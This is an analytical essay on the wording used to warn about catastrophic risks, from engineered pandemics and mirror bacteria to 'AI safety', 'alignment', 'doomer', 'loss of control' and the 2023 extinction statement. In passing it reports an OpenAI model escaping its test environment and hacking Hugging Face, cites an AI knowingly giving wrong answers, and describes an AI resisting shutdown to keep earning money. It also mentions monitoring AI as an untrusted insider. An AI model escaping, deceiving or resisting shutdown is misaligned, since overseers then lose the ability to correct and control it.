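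The term also doesn't indicate size. The guide cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. The two groups' median estimates ranged from 4% to 10% for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population, from about 1% to 3% for a biological catastrophe killing at least 10%, and from 0.002% to 1% for human extinction from a biological cause. 80,000 Hours warns that there is little evidence anyone can forecast accurately over decades. Still, a speaker who quotes a probability for "an engineered pandemic" needs to say how many people it would kill, because the lowest estimates for the first and last of these outcomes differ by a factor of 2,000.

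Another difficulty with "engineered pandemic" is that "engineered" describes the pandemic, although people have altered the pathogen. Some listeners may think of a pandemic that somebody planned. After years of argument about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, they may even hear an accusation. "Pandemic from an engineered pathogen" would avoid this but is three words longer. It also seems that nobody has tested whether the shorter phrase misleads people.

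Naming the event doesn't settle the argument about medicine either, because the tools someone could use to cause an engineered pandemic are also used to make vaccines. The Future of Life Institute addresses the benefits and the risks in one sentence, asking how people can live longer and healthier lives while avoiding risks such as engineered pandemics.

### Bioterrorism

"Bioterrorism" conveys an intent to harm, so it leaves out accidents, and most people would not use it for a government's weapons programme. 80,000 Hours suspects that deliberate misuse is more dangerous than accidental release, although it thinks a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack. The term therefore covers only part of the threat that most worries the organisation, and a law against bioterrorism might do nothing about careless laboratory work.

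The attacks people remember under this name were small. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement, a religious cult, contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so such letters could frighten a whole country without starting a pandemic.

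*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with seven people who had tried to draw attention to bioterrorism. One had struggled to get appointments with senior staff in Washington before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but members of Congress began contacting him the day after. Another thought the anthrax letters had done more to raise awareness than his own efforts.

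Campaigners had also used anthrax to make the danger vivid. One carried a bottle of harmless white powder into his talks with politicians to show how easily anthrax could pass through security. William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could seriously affect a large city. These props probably helped people remember the threat, but they led people to picture a poison in a bag, whereas a contagious virus could spread far beyond the place of release. The same campaigners also used contagious examples, notably Dark Winter, an exercise for officials that simulated a smallpox attack.

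"Bioterrorism" is also associated with a political dispute. Some public health experts objected to treating disease as a security matter because they thought spending on anthrax and smallpox took money from diseases such as HIV and malaria, which were already killing many people. A speaker trying to persuade doctors may find that some connect the word with that dispute.

### Gain-of-function research

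Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. In the best-known examples, from about 2011, scientists identified mutations that let H5N1, a bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural strains to watch for, while critics feared that the altered viruses might escape.

The term names a type of research, and listeners have to work out the possible disaster for themselves. "Advanced biotechnology" is similar in this respect, though far broader. The term suggests a laboratory accident more than an attack. It also leaves out unintentional discoveries, such as 80,000 Hours' example of vaccine research that uncovers mutations that make a disease more infectious.

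Taken literally, "gain of function" also covers much harmless work. To study MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, researchers may need to adapt the virus so that it infects laboratory mice. The virus gains a function, but this does not necessarily put people at greater risk. Scientists raised this kind of objection when the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function studies in 2014.

The US government used a more exact term when it ended that moratorium in December 2017. Its new policy concerned research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that researchers have strengthened and that might cause a pandemic. The term suits a funding rule, where officials must decide which experiments need extra review, but few journalists would put it in a headline.

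### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would reverse both. Scientists can already make some mirror molecules, but not a whole mirror bacterium. 80,000 Hours thinks that might become possible in less than a decade.

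In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria, warned against making them. Immune defences have to fit the molecules they act on, so they might fail against bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The bacteria would also have few natural predators and could become established in the environment. They might infect people, animals and plants, and one of the scientists said that "any exposure to contaminated dust or soil could be fatal."

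"Mirror life" is short, easy to remember and specific to one danger, but nothing in the term suggests harm. "Mirror bacteria" is a little better because people can at least tell that it refers to a germ. Listeners are less likely to confuse either term with GM food, but many won't know what it means, and some will probably think of science fiction.

The term "engineered pandemic" also does not fully cover the danger from mirror life. If people caught the infection from soil and did not pass it on, specialists could disagree about whether to call it a pandemic. The term also leaves out the collapse of crops and wild ecosystems, which might matter as much as the human disease. A speaker who wants to include mirror life would need a wider term or a second sentence.

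The example of mirror bacteria can support quite different policies. The 38 scientists want researchers to avoid making mirror organisms unless someone shows that it would be safe. The Hoover Institution mentions mirror bacteria among the new threats that could face a country that has fallen behind in biotechnology. Hoover does not propose making them, but a reader could finish the scientists' text wanting less research and Hoover's wanting more.

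### GCBR and the Johns Hopkins interviews

"Global catastrophic biological risk" is broad enough to include mirror bacteria, natural pandemics, accidents and attacks. For the main part of their study, Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held 44 telephone interviews over six months in 2017 to ask experts what they thought of the term. The experts came from 19 disciplines and 11 countries, and included life scientists, historians of plague, doctors and security specialists.

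The interviewers described a global catastrophic risk as a situation that could affect the whole human species or radically change the course of civilisation. Each expert then gave a definition and examples of a biological one, and many commented on the term itself. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme. They mostly used words such as "some" and "several" to report how common each view was, so the study covers the arguments well but doesn't show how many experts held each view.

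Some interviewees liked the term because every word has a purpose: the event is global in reach, catastrophic in impact and biological in nature. "I can't think of any of the four words that's redundant," one said. Others valued its link to "global catastrophic risk", which was already becoming more common.

Criticism was more common. Even some who defended the term found it a mouthful, and one complained that a four-letter acronym is worse than a three-letter one. Another interviewee worried that "global catastrophe" would make listeners roll their eyes at yet another prediction of the apocalypse. People who had worked in international health warned that the term would be hard to translate, which is a serious fault because the problem needs a worldwide response.

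Several experts thought the term could sound like a "boutique interest of the developed world". It separates rare disasters from diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, which already kill many people in poorer countries. A better term would not remove this objection, because it is partly about priorities. A health minister whose hospitals are full of children with malaria may still ask why a hypothetical pandemic should come first. But the current term could make that discussion harder to start.

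The experts also disagreed about what the term covered, even after hearing the description. Their examples included the Black Death, HIV, the potato disease that contributed to famine in Ireland, and syphilis in Hawaii, which reduced fertility for generations. Several suggested that the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa might qualify. According to the Hoover Institution, that epidemic killed more than 10,000 people, about a thousandth of the toll of the influenza pandemic that Bostrom and Cirkovic used as an example of a global catastrophe. One expert, by contrast, would not call an event existential unless it killed at least five billion people.

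Specialists who use the term every day can have the same trouble. Aldred (2022), in *Existential Biorisk vs. GCBR*, describes a discussion of research priorities that went on for half an hour before the participants realised why they disagreed. Some cared only about disasters that might be existential, and others about a wider range. Aldred proposed "existential biorisk" as a separate term. He had heard the argument that all work on GCBRs also helps against the worst cases, but he thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same mix of projects were best for both purposes.

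### Whether "pandemic" is enough

When the Johns Hopkins interviewers asked for a better term, people most often suggested "pandemic". Other suggestions included "global bio-threats" and "high-impact bio-scenario", which sound hardly more natural than GCBR. Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise campaigners to use "pandemic" as a memorable stand-in for the whole category. They argue that it covers both the certainty of another influenza pandemic and the growing danger of an engineered one.

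80,000 Hours has changed its own titles in a similar direction. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* replaced a 2016 profile on biosecurity, and the current guide is *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. The newest title is the easiest to understand, and "catastrophic" usefully distinguishes its subject from milder outbreaks, since "pandemic" covers events of very different severity. The 2009 swine flu killed roughly 12,000 Americans, while the 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people worldwide.

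However, the interviews give a reason to doubt this advice. Most of the experts readily named natural pandemics, such as the 1918 influenza, as examples of a GCBR. Those who named engineered pathogens thought these were more likely than natural ones to cause permanent losses, because a natural germ that kills very quickly tends to lose its hosts before they can infect others, and because humanity had recovered from every natural pandemic so far. If experts in a study of catastrophic risk think mainly of natural disease, the public will probably do the same when it hears "pandemic".

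Schoch-Spana and colleagues warn that thinking only about natural threats could leave society unprepared for germs designed to cause extreme harm, and they recommend presenting a set of scenarios that includes an engineered one. That would help in a report or a briefing, but not when "pandemic" is the only word that reaches the audience. However, the experts were responding to the longer term, "GCBR", and most of them didn't think of engineered disease either.

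The choice of term depends largely on what the speaker wants people to do. Many of the interviewees thought that the response to an outbreak would be similar whatever its origin. Hospitals would need spare capacity, and governments would need to detect the disease and produce vaccines quickly. "Pandemic" is good enough for a campaign about these measures. But the measures needed to prevent a pandemic depend on its origin. Better hygiene on pig and poultry farms can reduce the chance of a natural one, while preventing an engineered one requires laboratory security and oversight of dangerous experiments. A legislator who has only heard about "pandemics" may not see why a bill on preparedness should regulate laboratories.

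A minority of the interviewees also objected to treating a catastrophe as a larger version of an ordinary outbreak. One compared this to confusing a "rainy day in Florida" with a major hurricane, and feared that an extreme risk would not get the planning and money it needed if it seemed routine.

The interviews also took place before Covid-19, which made the word "pandemic" far more familiar but gave people a particular disease to imagine. Covid-19 has caused around seven million recorded deaths, and most people who caught it survived. Someone who now hears "the next pandemic" may picture more lockdowns and vaccines rather than a disease that could kill a large part of humanity.

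### Whether people dislike the engineered version

Adding "engineered" to "pandemic" would correct the impression of a natural outbreak. A campaigner might still leave the word out for fear of sounding alarmist, as some Johns Hopkins interviewees thought "GCBR" did. Study 1 by Rethink Priorities tested a similar concern on about 1,400 US adults.

The researchers wrote a mild description and a more controversial one for each of eight causes, including climate change, AI risk and animal welfare. For each cause, respondents saw one of the two descriptions at random, so about 700 people read each version. They did not see the causes' names, and they rated how much they liked a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause.

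The mild description of pandemic work was about strengthening global health systems to detect outbreaks, respond to them and reduce their impact. The other was about preventing disastrous pandemics, "including from manmade illnesses, which could threaten the destruction of humanity". Respondents appeared to like the two equally. The method could detect differences, since the choice of description mattered a lot for farmed animals and for the possible welfare of digital minds.

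This is encouraging for anyone who wants to mention engineered disease, although the two descriptions differ in more than one way. The mild one includes a promise of better health systems, and the stronger one mentions man-made illness and the end of humanity. If people liked one of these changes and disliked another, the effects could have cancelled out. The pilot was also too small to rule out a modest difference. It measured liking, so it can't show whether the stronger description made people believe such a pandemic could happen or understand how it might.

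The study also did not measure interest. Relatively few people in the British study wanted to learn more about "pandemic preparedness", but Rethink Priorities thinks a fuller description that mentioned man-made pandemics might have changed the result.

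## AI safety, alignment and doom: terms for the danger from AI

The best-known terms for the danger from AI, "AI safety" and "AI alignment", name the work of preventing harm, so listeners have to guess which harm the speaker means. By contrast, "engineered pandemic" names a disaster, and "gain-of-function research" names experiments that might cause one. Researchers who fear human extinction from AI have changed terms several times since 2014, usually because other people had begun to use the old one for something milder.

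### How "AI safety" widened

Early writers on the danger from AI talked about "Friendly AI" or "the control problem". Around 2015, many of them began to call their field "AI safety", partly to win acceptance. Most AI researchers were sceptical about the risk of extinction, but few could object to preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and "AI safety" covered both concerns.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, deals with accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the 2016 paper does not directly discuss existential risk.

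Listeners therefore had little reason to connect "AI safety" with extinction. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment* warns that people intuitively take the term to mean "preventing accidents with AI". Even experts in neighbouring fields could miss the intended meaning. Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that Aaronson admitted he had thought, a few months earlier, that "AI safety" was more or less synonymous with "AI ethics", which deals with issues such as fairness and transparency, and that he had since learned the two communities "despise each other".

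Some people who know that the subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, still misread "safety". According to *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, they think a harmless but useless machine would count as success, or that safety means never taking a risk.

Using "safety" only for the prevention of extinction would cause a different problem. If a company called its AI "safe" because it would never wipe out humanity, but it killed people every week, the public would rightly feel deceived. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wider definition that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, even though these researchers often behave as if the field were mainly about catastrophic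 risks from future systems. The definition matters because it influences which experts politicians consult.

Critch and Krueger, who themselves write about extinction, agree that "AI safety" should cover problems of any size. People ordinarily use the word "safety" that broadly too. The broad meaning is probably better, but anyone who wants to warn about extinction then needs another term.

### The two meanings of "alignment"

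"Alignment" seemed to be a narrower term. Critch and Krueger trace it to a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, who asked how to create an AI agent that would "reliably pursue the goals it is given" and, separately, how to specify beneficial goals. People have since used "alignment" for either task.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes how the word "alignment" spread. Most AI researchers paid little attention to the alignment problem until GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French by continuing a user's list of translated fruit names, but it didn't follow plain instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to make such models do what users asked, and "alignment" became the name of an everyday commercial task.

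Alignment originally meant the problem of making an AI *want* to do what people want. In that sense, a model that fails because it doesn't know how to do something isn't misaligned. In the looser sense, the term also covers failures of ability, such as an image generator drawing a hand with six fingers.

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the blogger Roko proposed separate words for two tasks that are both called "alignment". "Aimability" means making an AI do what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing the goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko compares "alignment" to using one word for both designing car engines and deciding where to drive. In Roko's Twitter polls, people split fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. The respondents weren't representative of the public, but they disagreed even though they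 probably knew more about AI than most people. Specialists sometimes write "intent alignment" or "value alignment" to show which they mean, though headline writers will usually drop the extra word.

The difference matters when a company announces that its model is well aligned. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants is dangerous if the operator wants to start a pandemic, but someone who takes "aligned" to mean "good" will feel reassured by the announcement. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

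The company may also mean only that its own staff think the model is aligned. Checking whether they are right may be harder than aligning the model, according to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, because developers train a model by trial and error and do not program its goals directly. The essay concludes that all the main ambiguities in "alignment" make the situation sound better than it is. The word has become respectable enough that a researcher recently assured a colleague that they only did alignment, not the crazy safety stuff. The colleague thought that five years earlier the researcher might have said they only did safety, not the crazy alignment stuff.

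### "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Critch and Krueger used "existential safety" to bring extinction back into the name. They separated it from "AI safety" because progress on one is not always progress on the other. A technique that makes today's systems safer might fail on more powerful ones and give people a false sense of security.

The replacement term, "AI existential safety", brought back the ambiguity of "existential". Critch and Krueger concentrate on extinction, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines the term as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance", which could include a permanent tyranny. People can also easily shorten the term back to "AI safety" in conversation.

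Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about extinction from AI, promoted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is much harder to misread. It means the work of preventing AI from killing everyone, so companies are unlikely to use it for work like making chatbots polite. But it sounds like a joke and would look odd in a bill or a grant application. It also leaves out disasters that people survive, and it suggests that the alternative is everyone's death, which some people who worry about AI consider an overstatement.

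The term has not spread widely. MIRI (2023), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". It may have added the older term in brackets because even its regular readers might not have understood the new one alone.

A silly name can still succeed. *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* complains about "FOOM", an insiders' word for an AI that improves itself explosively fast. A commenter replied that "woke" is a slightly silly name too, yet activists built an international coalition against the politics they labelled with it. However, "woke" is much shorter than "notkilleveryoneism", with one syllable rather than seven.

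### "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk"

Some people wanted a calmer term. Around 2017, a forum post argued that those who feared extinction should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", in Amodei and colleagues' sense of the word.

The post mainly criticised the term "AI risk" for making people think of superintelligent machines killing everyone. Sceptics who reject that scenario dismiss "AI risk" altogether, even if they worry about biased software in the courts. The two sides therefore appear to disagree about everything, when they disagree only about the largest disasters.

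The word "accident" puts small and large cases on one scale. Self-driving car crashes and the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, are near the bottom. A household robot that cooks the cat because someone told it to cook something for dinner is further up, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal is at the top. Listeners can start with cases they already believe in and move in small steps to the superintelligence.

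"Accident" also makes clear to newcomers that harm can happen without anyone intending it, whereas with "risk" they could still imagine an evil robot. Officials could bring up accidents in a meeting with less fear of ridicule. Engineers already talk about car accidents and bridge collapses rather than "car risk" and "bridge risk".

Some readers of the post replied that "AI accidents" made them think of robots bumping into things and gave no idea of scale. Researchers might agree to prevent AI accidents with only such small cases in mind, much as an opponent of GM food might agree that advanced biotechnology is dangerous. One reader objected that an accident is a departure from how a system normally works, but the danger from advanced AI could come from a system that follows its specification perfectly.

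The term can be checked against the main types of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes four, partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. The examples in the table come from the paper, except the last, which paraphrases its definition.

| Type of harm | Example | Accident by the 2016 definition? | Accident in ordinary speech? |
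|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | No | No |
| Misalignment | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes, if poor design is the cause | Doubtful |
| Mistake | An AI running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance | Yes | Yes |
| Structural risk | People and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Unclear | Doubtful |

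"Accident" clearly excludes deliberate misuse. Whether it covers an AI that pursues a goal against its makers' wishes depends on whose intentions count. The makers did not intend the harm, but the AI caused it knowingly, at least in the broad sense in which Shah and colleagues use "knowingly". Similarly, few people would call a prison escape an accident, because the prisoners intended it even though the guards did not.

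The word "accident" could also lead people to support the wrong precautions. Shah and colleagues think that testing and other standard engineering practices can greatly reduce the danger from mistakes. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They also recommend measures against misalignment that treat the AI as an untrusted insider, such as limiting its access and monitoring what it does. A legislator who has heard only about "AI accidents" may vote for more testing and see no need for these other measures.

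### "Doomer"

People who fear extinction from AI chose the terms above for their own work, but "doomer" is mostly a name that others give them. The word is related to "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to disaster.

*Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the word turns a belief into an identity. People who think extinction is likely can change their minds in response to a good argument, but this is harder if the belief makes them members of a group. Some people also use "doomer" as an insult, and it resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss older ones. The word also has no agreed definition. The writer had assumed it meant someone with a P(doom) above about 80%, but found that a few people at a party understood it differently. A journalist who writes about "doomers" could be grouping people who see a 10% chance of disaster with people who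 are nearly certain of it. The post suggests "AI pessimist" for anyone who needs a short name, or a longer phrase that states the belief.

A critic of the movement replied that a group spending tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy needs a name, because other people will want to discuss it. Critics had been told that "AI safety" now belonged to people with a different programme and that "doomers" was rude. This critic would rather be rude than inaccurate, but offered to use another name if the movement agreed on one.

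The reply is reasonable, since people who keep abandoning their own names can hardly expect outsiders to keep track of them. But it doesn't show that "doomer" is accurate, because people define it so differently. The critic conceded that "AI pessimist" wasn't a terrible candidate, but expected other people to take it over if it caught on, as they had taken over "AI safety".

### "Superintelligence", "loss of control" and "rogue AI"

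Campaigners also use phrases that describe the danger more directly. Pollsters have asked how much some of these dangers worry people, but apparently not what people think the phrases mean. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated how much they agreed with concerns about humans losing control to AI. Two people could give the same rating with quite different events in mind.

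The evidence about the term "AI" itself is better. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. People who picture a chatbot may not see how it could threaten anyone's life, and this may be a more common problem for campaigners than people picturing killer robots.

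What people picture when they hear "AI" may also affect opinion polls. In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while a Pew survey found 50% concerned and 10% excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* attributes the difference between the polls to what respondents thought "AI" meant. But the questions also differed, and people can worry about a technology they think is worth having.

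Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 to 4. Superintelligence came 13th, though its average was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh. The survey defined ceding control as AI gradually making more of society's decisions, and the longer description used advertising and YouTube recommendations as examples, so the higher ranking doesn't mean that people feared an AI takeover more when it had a different name.

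Every participant in that survey saw at least a one-sentence definition, so the survey can't show what "superintelligence" means to people who hear the word alone. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a longer description with examples. Across all the issues, their average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants may already have had settled views, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

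The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults that used "superhuman AI", with a brief description, for what specialists often call superintelligence. 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The wording probably helped respondents understand the question, but it makes the result weak evidence of how they would react to "superintelligence", the word used in recent public statements calling for limits on the technology.

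"Loss of control" has several meanings even among specialists. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses it for the outcome that safety work on superintelligence has to avoid. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes losing local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from losing general control, when no human can. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to "set and get goals". By that definition, people can lose control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and one group can lose it while another keeps it.

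The last meaning may be close to what many voters hear. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer who canvassed for politicians who favour AI safety reports that voters are newly willing to discuss existential risk and responded well to phrases such as "we could lose control over it". A sceptical reader pointed out that employers, large companies and governments already decide how AI affects most people. A voter who agrees that "we" are losing control may be thinking of these institutions rather than an AI taking over. Neither the volunteer nor the reader had asked voters what they meant.

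"Rogue AI" is easier to picture but may mislead, because "rogue" suggests that a machine has turned against people out of malice, and the specialists' argument doesn't depend on malice. An AI told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would make less money if it were off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent rejected the idea that the danger "stems from rogue AI" and pointed instead to slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality.

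People can associate AI with science fiction films without dismissing the danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. In July, participants found the catastrophic risks speculative. The August script described how an OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction, but they no longer found the risks implausible. The August script also mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparisons. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds and did not randomly assign people to versions, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

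Researchers could easily test directly what people understand by "loss of control". GovAI, a research centre, showed people terms such as "AI" and "robotics" and asked which technologies each term covered. Researchers could ask the same about "loss of control", using a list that ran from an algorithm that rejects job applicants to an AI that no human can switch off. They would also need to check whether respondents were paying attention, because some people in GovAI's study who were shown "robotics" failed to select industrial robots, and this kind of omission was more common among inattentive respondents.

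### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

An organisation that uses one of these terms in its name also tells people which risks it works on. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, its aim was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's press release of that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, explains that the institute's new name will "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

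In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. Both men may be right about the daily work, but the original aim was much wider than security, and the government had now publicly ruled out two subjects that many people would include under "AI safety".

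The new name is less clear about an AI that acts against its makers' wishes. "Security" usually brings to mind protection from hostile people. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and places existential threats under it, so a reader who uses that definition might conclude that the institute had dropped those threats. But Kyle wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come both from people misusing AI and "from the models themselves". The institute's remit still included that second danger, though neither its name nor the examples in the press release showed this.

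Kyle also told the committee chair that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such an institute, but he gave no evidence of what the public expected. Some of the technology press misread the name as meaning computer security, as in TechRadar's headline *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as now dedicated to countering "AI cyber threats", although the government's first example had been chemical and biological weapons.

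## One-sentence statements and what they leave out

A term can name the subject of a warning, but claiming that something terrible might happen takes a sentence. Campaigners want that sentence to be short, because a journalist may quote only one line and readers may remember only half of it. They also want people to understand it correctly, which usually takes more words, and each qualification that prevents a misreading makes the sentence harder to quote. For example, someone who warns that "AI could kill everyone" can add that the danger comes from future AI, so that people don't think of today's chatbots, and that it depends on people losing control of that AI, so that they don't think the deaths are certain.

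### When a better noun avoids the trade-off

A better noun can sometimes make a warning both shorter and more precise, as when "engineered pandemics" replaces "risks from advanced biotechnology". "Nuclear winter" also describes how the harm happens, so people who had thought only of blast and radiation could learn from the name that a nuclear war might make the world cold. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco coined the name, and he and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, made it famous in a 1983 paper. They argued that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the land, so that crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

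The name "nuclear winter" leaves out the smoke and the famine that might kill more people than the bombs. "Winter" also implies a particular severity, so some climate scientists who expected milder cooling spoke of a "nuclear autumn" instead.

Nobody seems to have found a name for the danger from AI that is as good as "nuclear winter". People who fear extinction from AI disagree about how it would happen, and a name that included a mechanism would commit them all to one account. A new noun doesn't help much if listeners have to learn it. "Superintelligence" can replace a long phrase about AI that far outperforms humans, but people who don't know the word need the phrase anyway. "Nuclear" and "winter" were familiar long before anyone put them together. A speaker who wants to include a probability, a date or a condition has to make the sentence longer, because no noun can replace these.

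### The 2023 statement, phrase by phrase

The best-known short warning about AI is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The left-hand column of the table contains all the words in order.

| Phrase | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | Someone should reduce the danger | Who, how and by how much |
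| "the risk of extinction" | The danger is that everyone dies | How likely this is, and when it might happen |
| "from AI" | AI would be the cause | Which AI, and whether it would act by itself or as somebody's weapon |
| "should be a global priority" | The danger deserves attention worldwide | What anyone should give up for it |
| "alongside other societal-scale risks" | AI belongs in a group with other dangers | Whether it is as serious as they are |
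| "such as pandemics and nuclear war" | Two other members of the group | Whether an ordinary pandemic counts, or only a much worse one |

The sentence contains no mechanism, probability, date or policy. Much of its force comes from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Most readers already accept that governments should try to prevent both, and in May 2023 they had recently lived through Covid-19. But every pandemic so far has left survivors, and a nuclear war probably would too, so the comparison groups extinction with disasters that are usually smaller. Readers can respond by taking AI more seriously or by taking "extinction" less literally.

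The comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war became stronger when people repeated it. Two risks can be priorities alongside each other without being equally large, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote that the signatories considered it "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

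### Why the organisers kept it short

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Another of his reasons for keeping the statement short was that "people might object to small details" in a longer one (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

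The Center explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion and show how many experts were worried. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. News reports could quote the whole statement and leave out the preamble.

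An earlier letter shows that proposing a policy can put off potential signatories. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. According to Roose, few people from the leading AI companies signed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May statement had even less nuance, but it did not mention a pause. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organiser and other things had also changed in the two months between the letters, so the missing policy may not explain all of the difference in who signed.

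The other omissions also made the statement easier to sign. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 90% can both agree that the world should reduce it. People can sign whether they expect the danger in five years or fifty, and whether they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen or that an AI will act on its own.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the statement although he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, he wrote that the headlines about extinction had surprised him. He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had read the statement as meaning that. He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison.

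Schneier's case is only one example, but in it an expert misread a 22-word sentence that he had to decide whether to sign. His misreading also weakens the statement as evidence of what experts believe. The signatures show that many prominent people would publicly endorse the sentence, but not how many of them thought extinction was likely, or how soon they thought it might happen.

Meyer argued that the lack of detail must have appealed to AI company leaders, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit them. Hendrycks hoped the statement would lead people to think about policies later. The complaint about missing detail came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) called his post vague because he gave no specific examples and suggested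 no new legislation, and predicted that he was "more likely to create anxiety than change". A short statement can start a discussion, but legislators who are already persuaded need to know what to do next.

### How Americans responded to the 22 words

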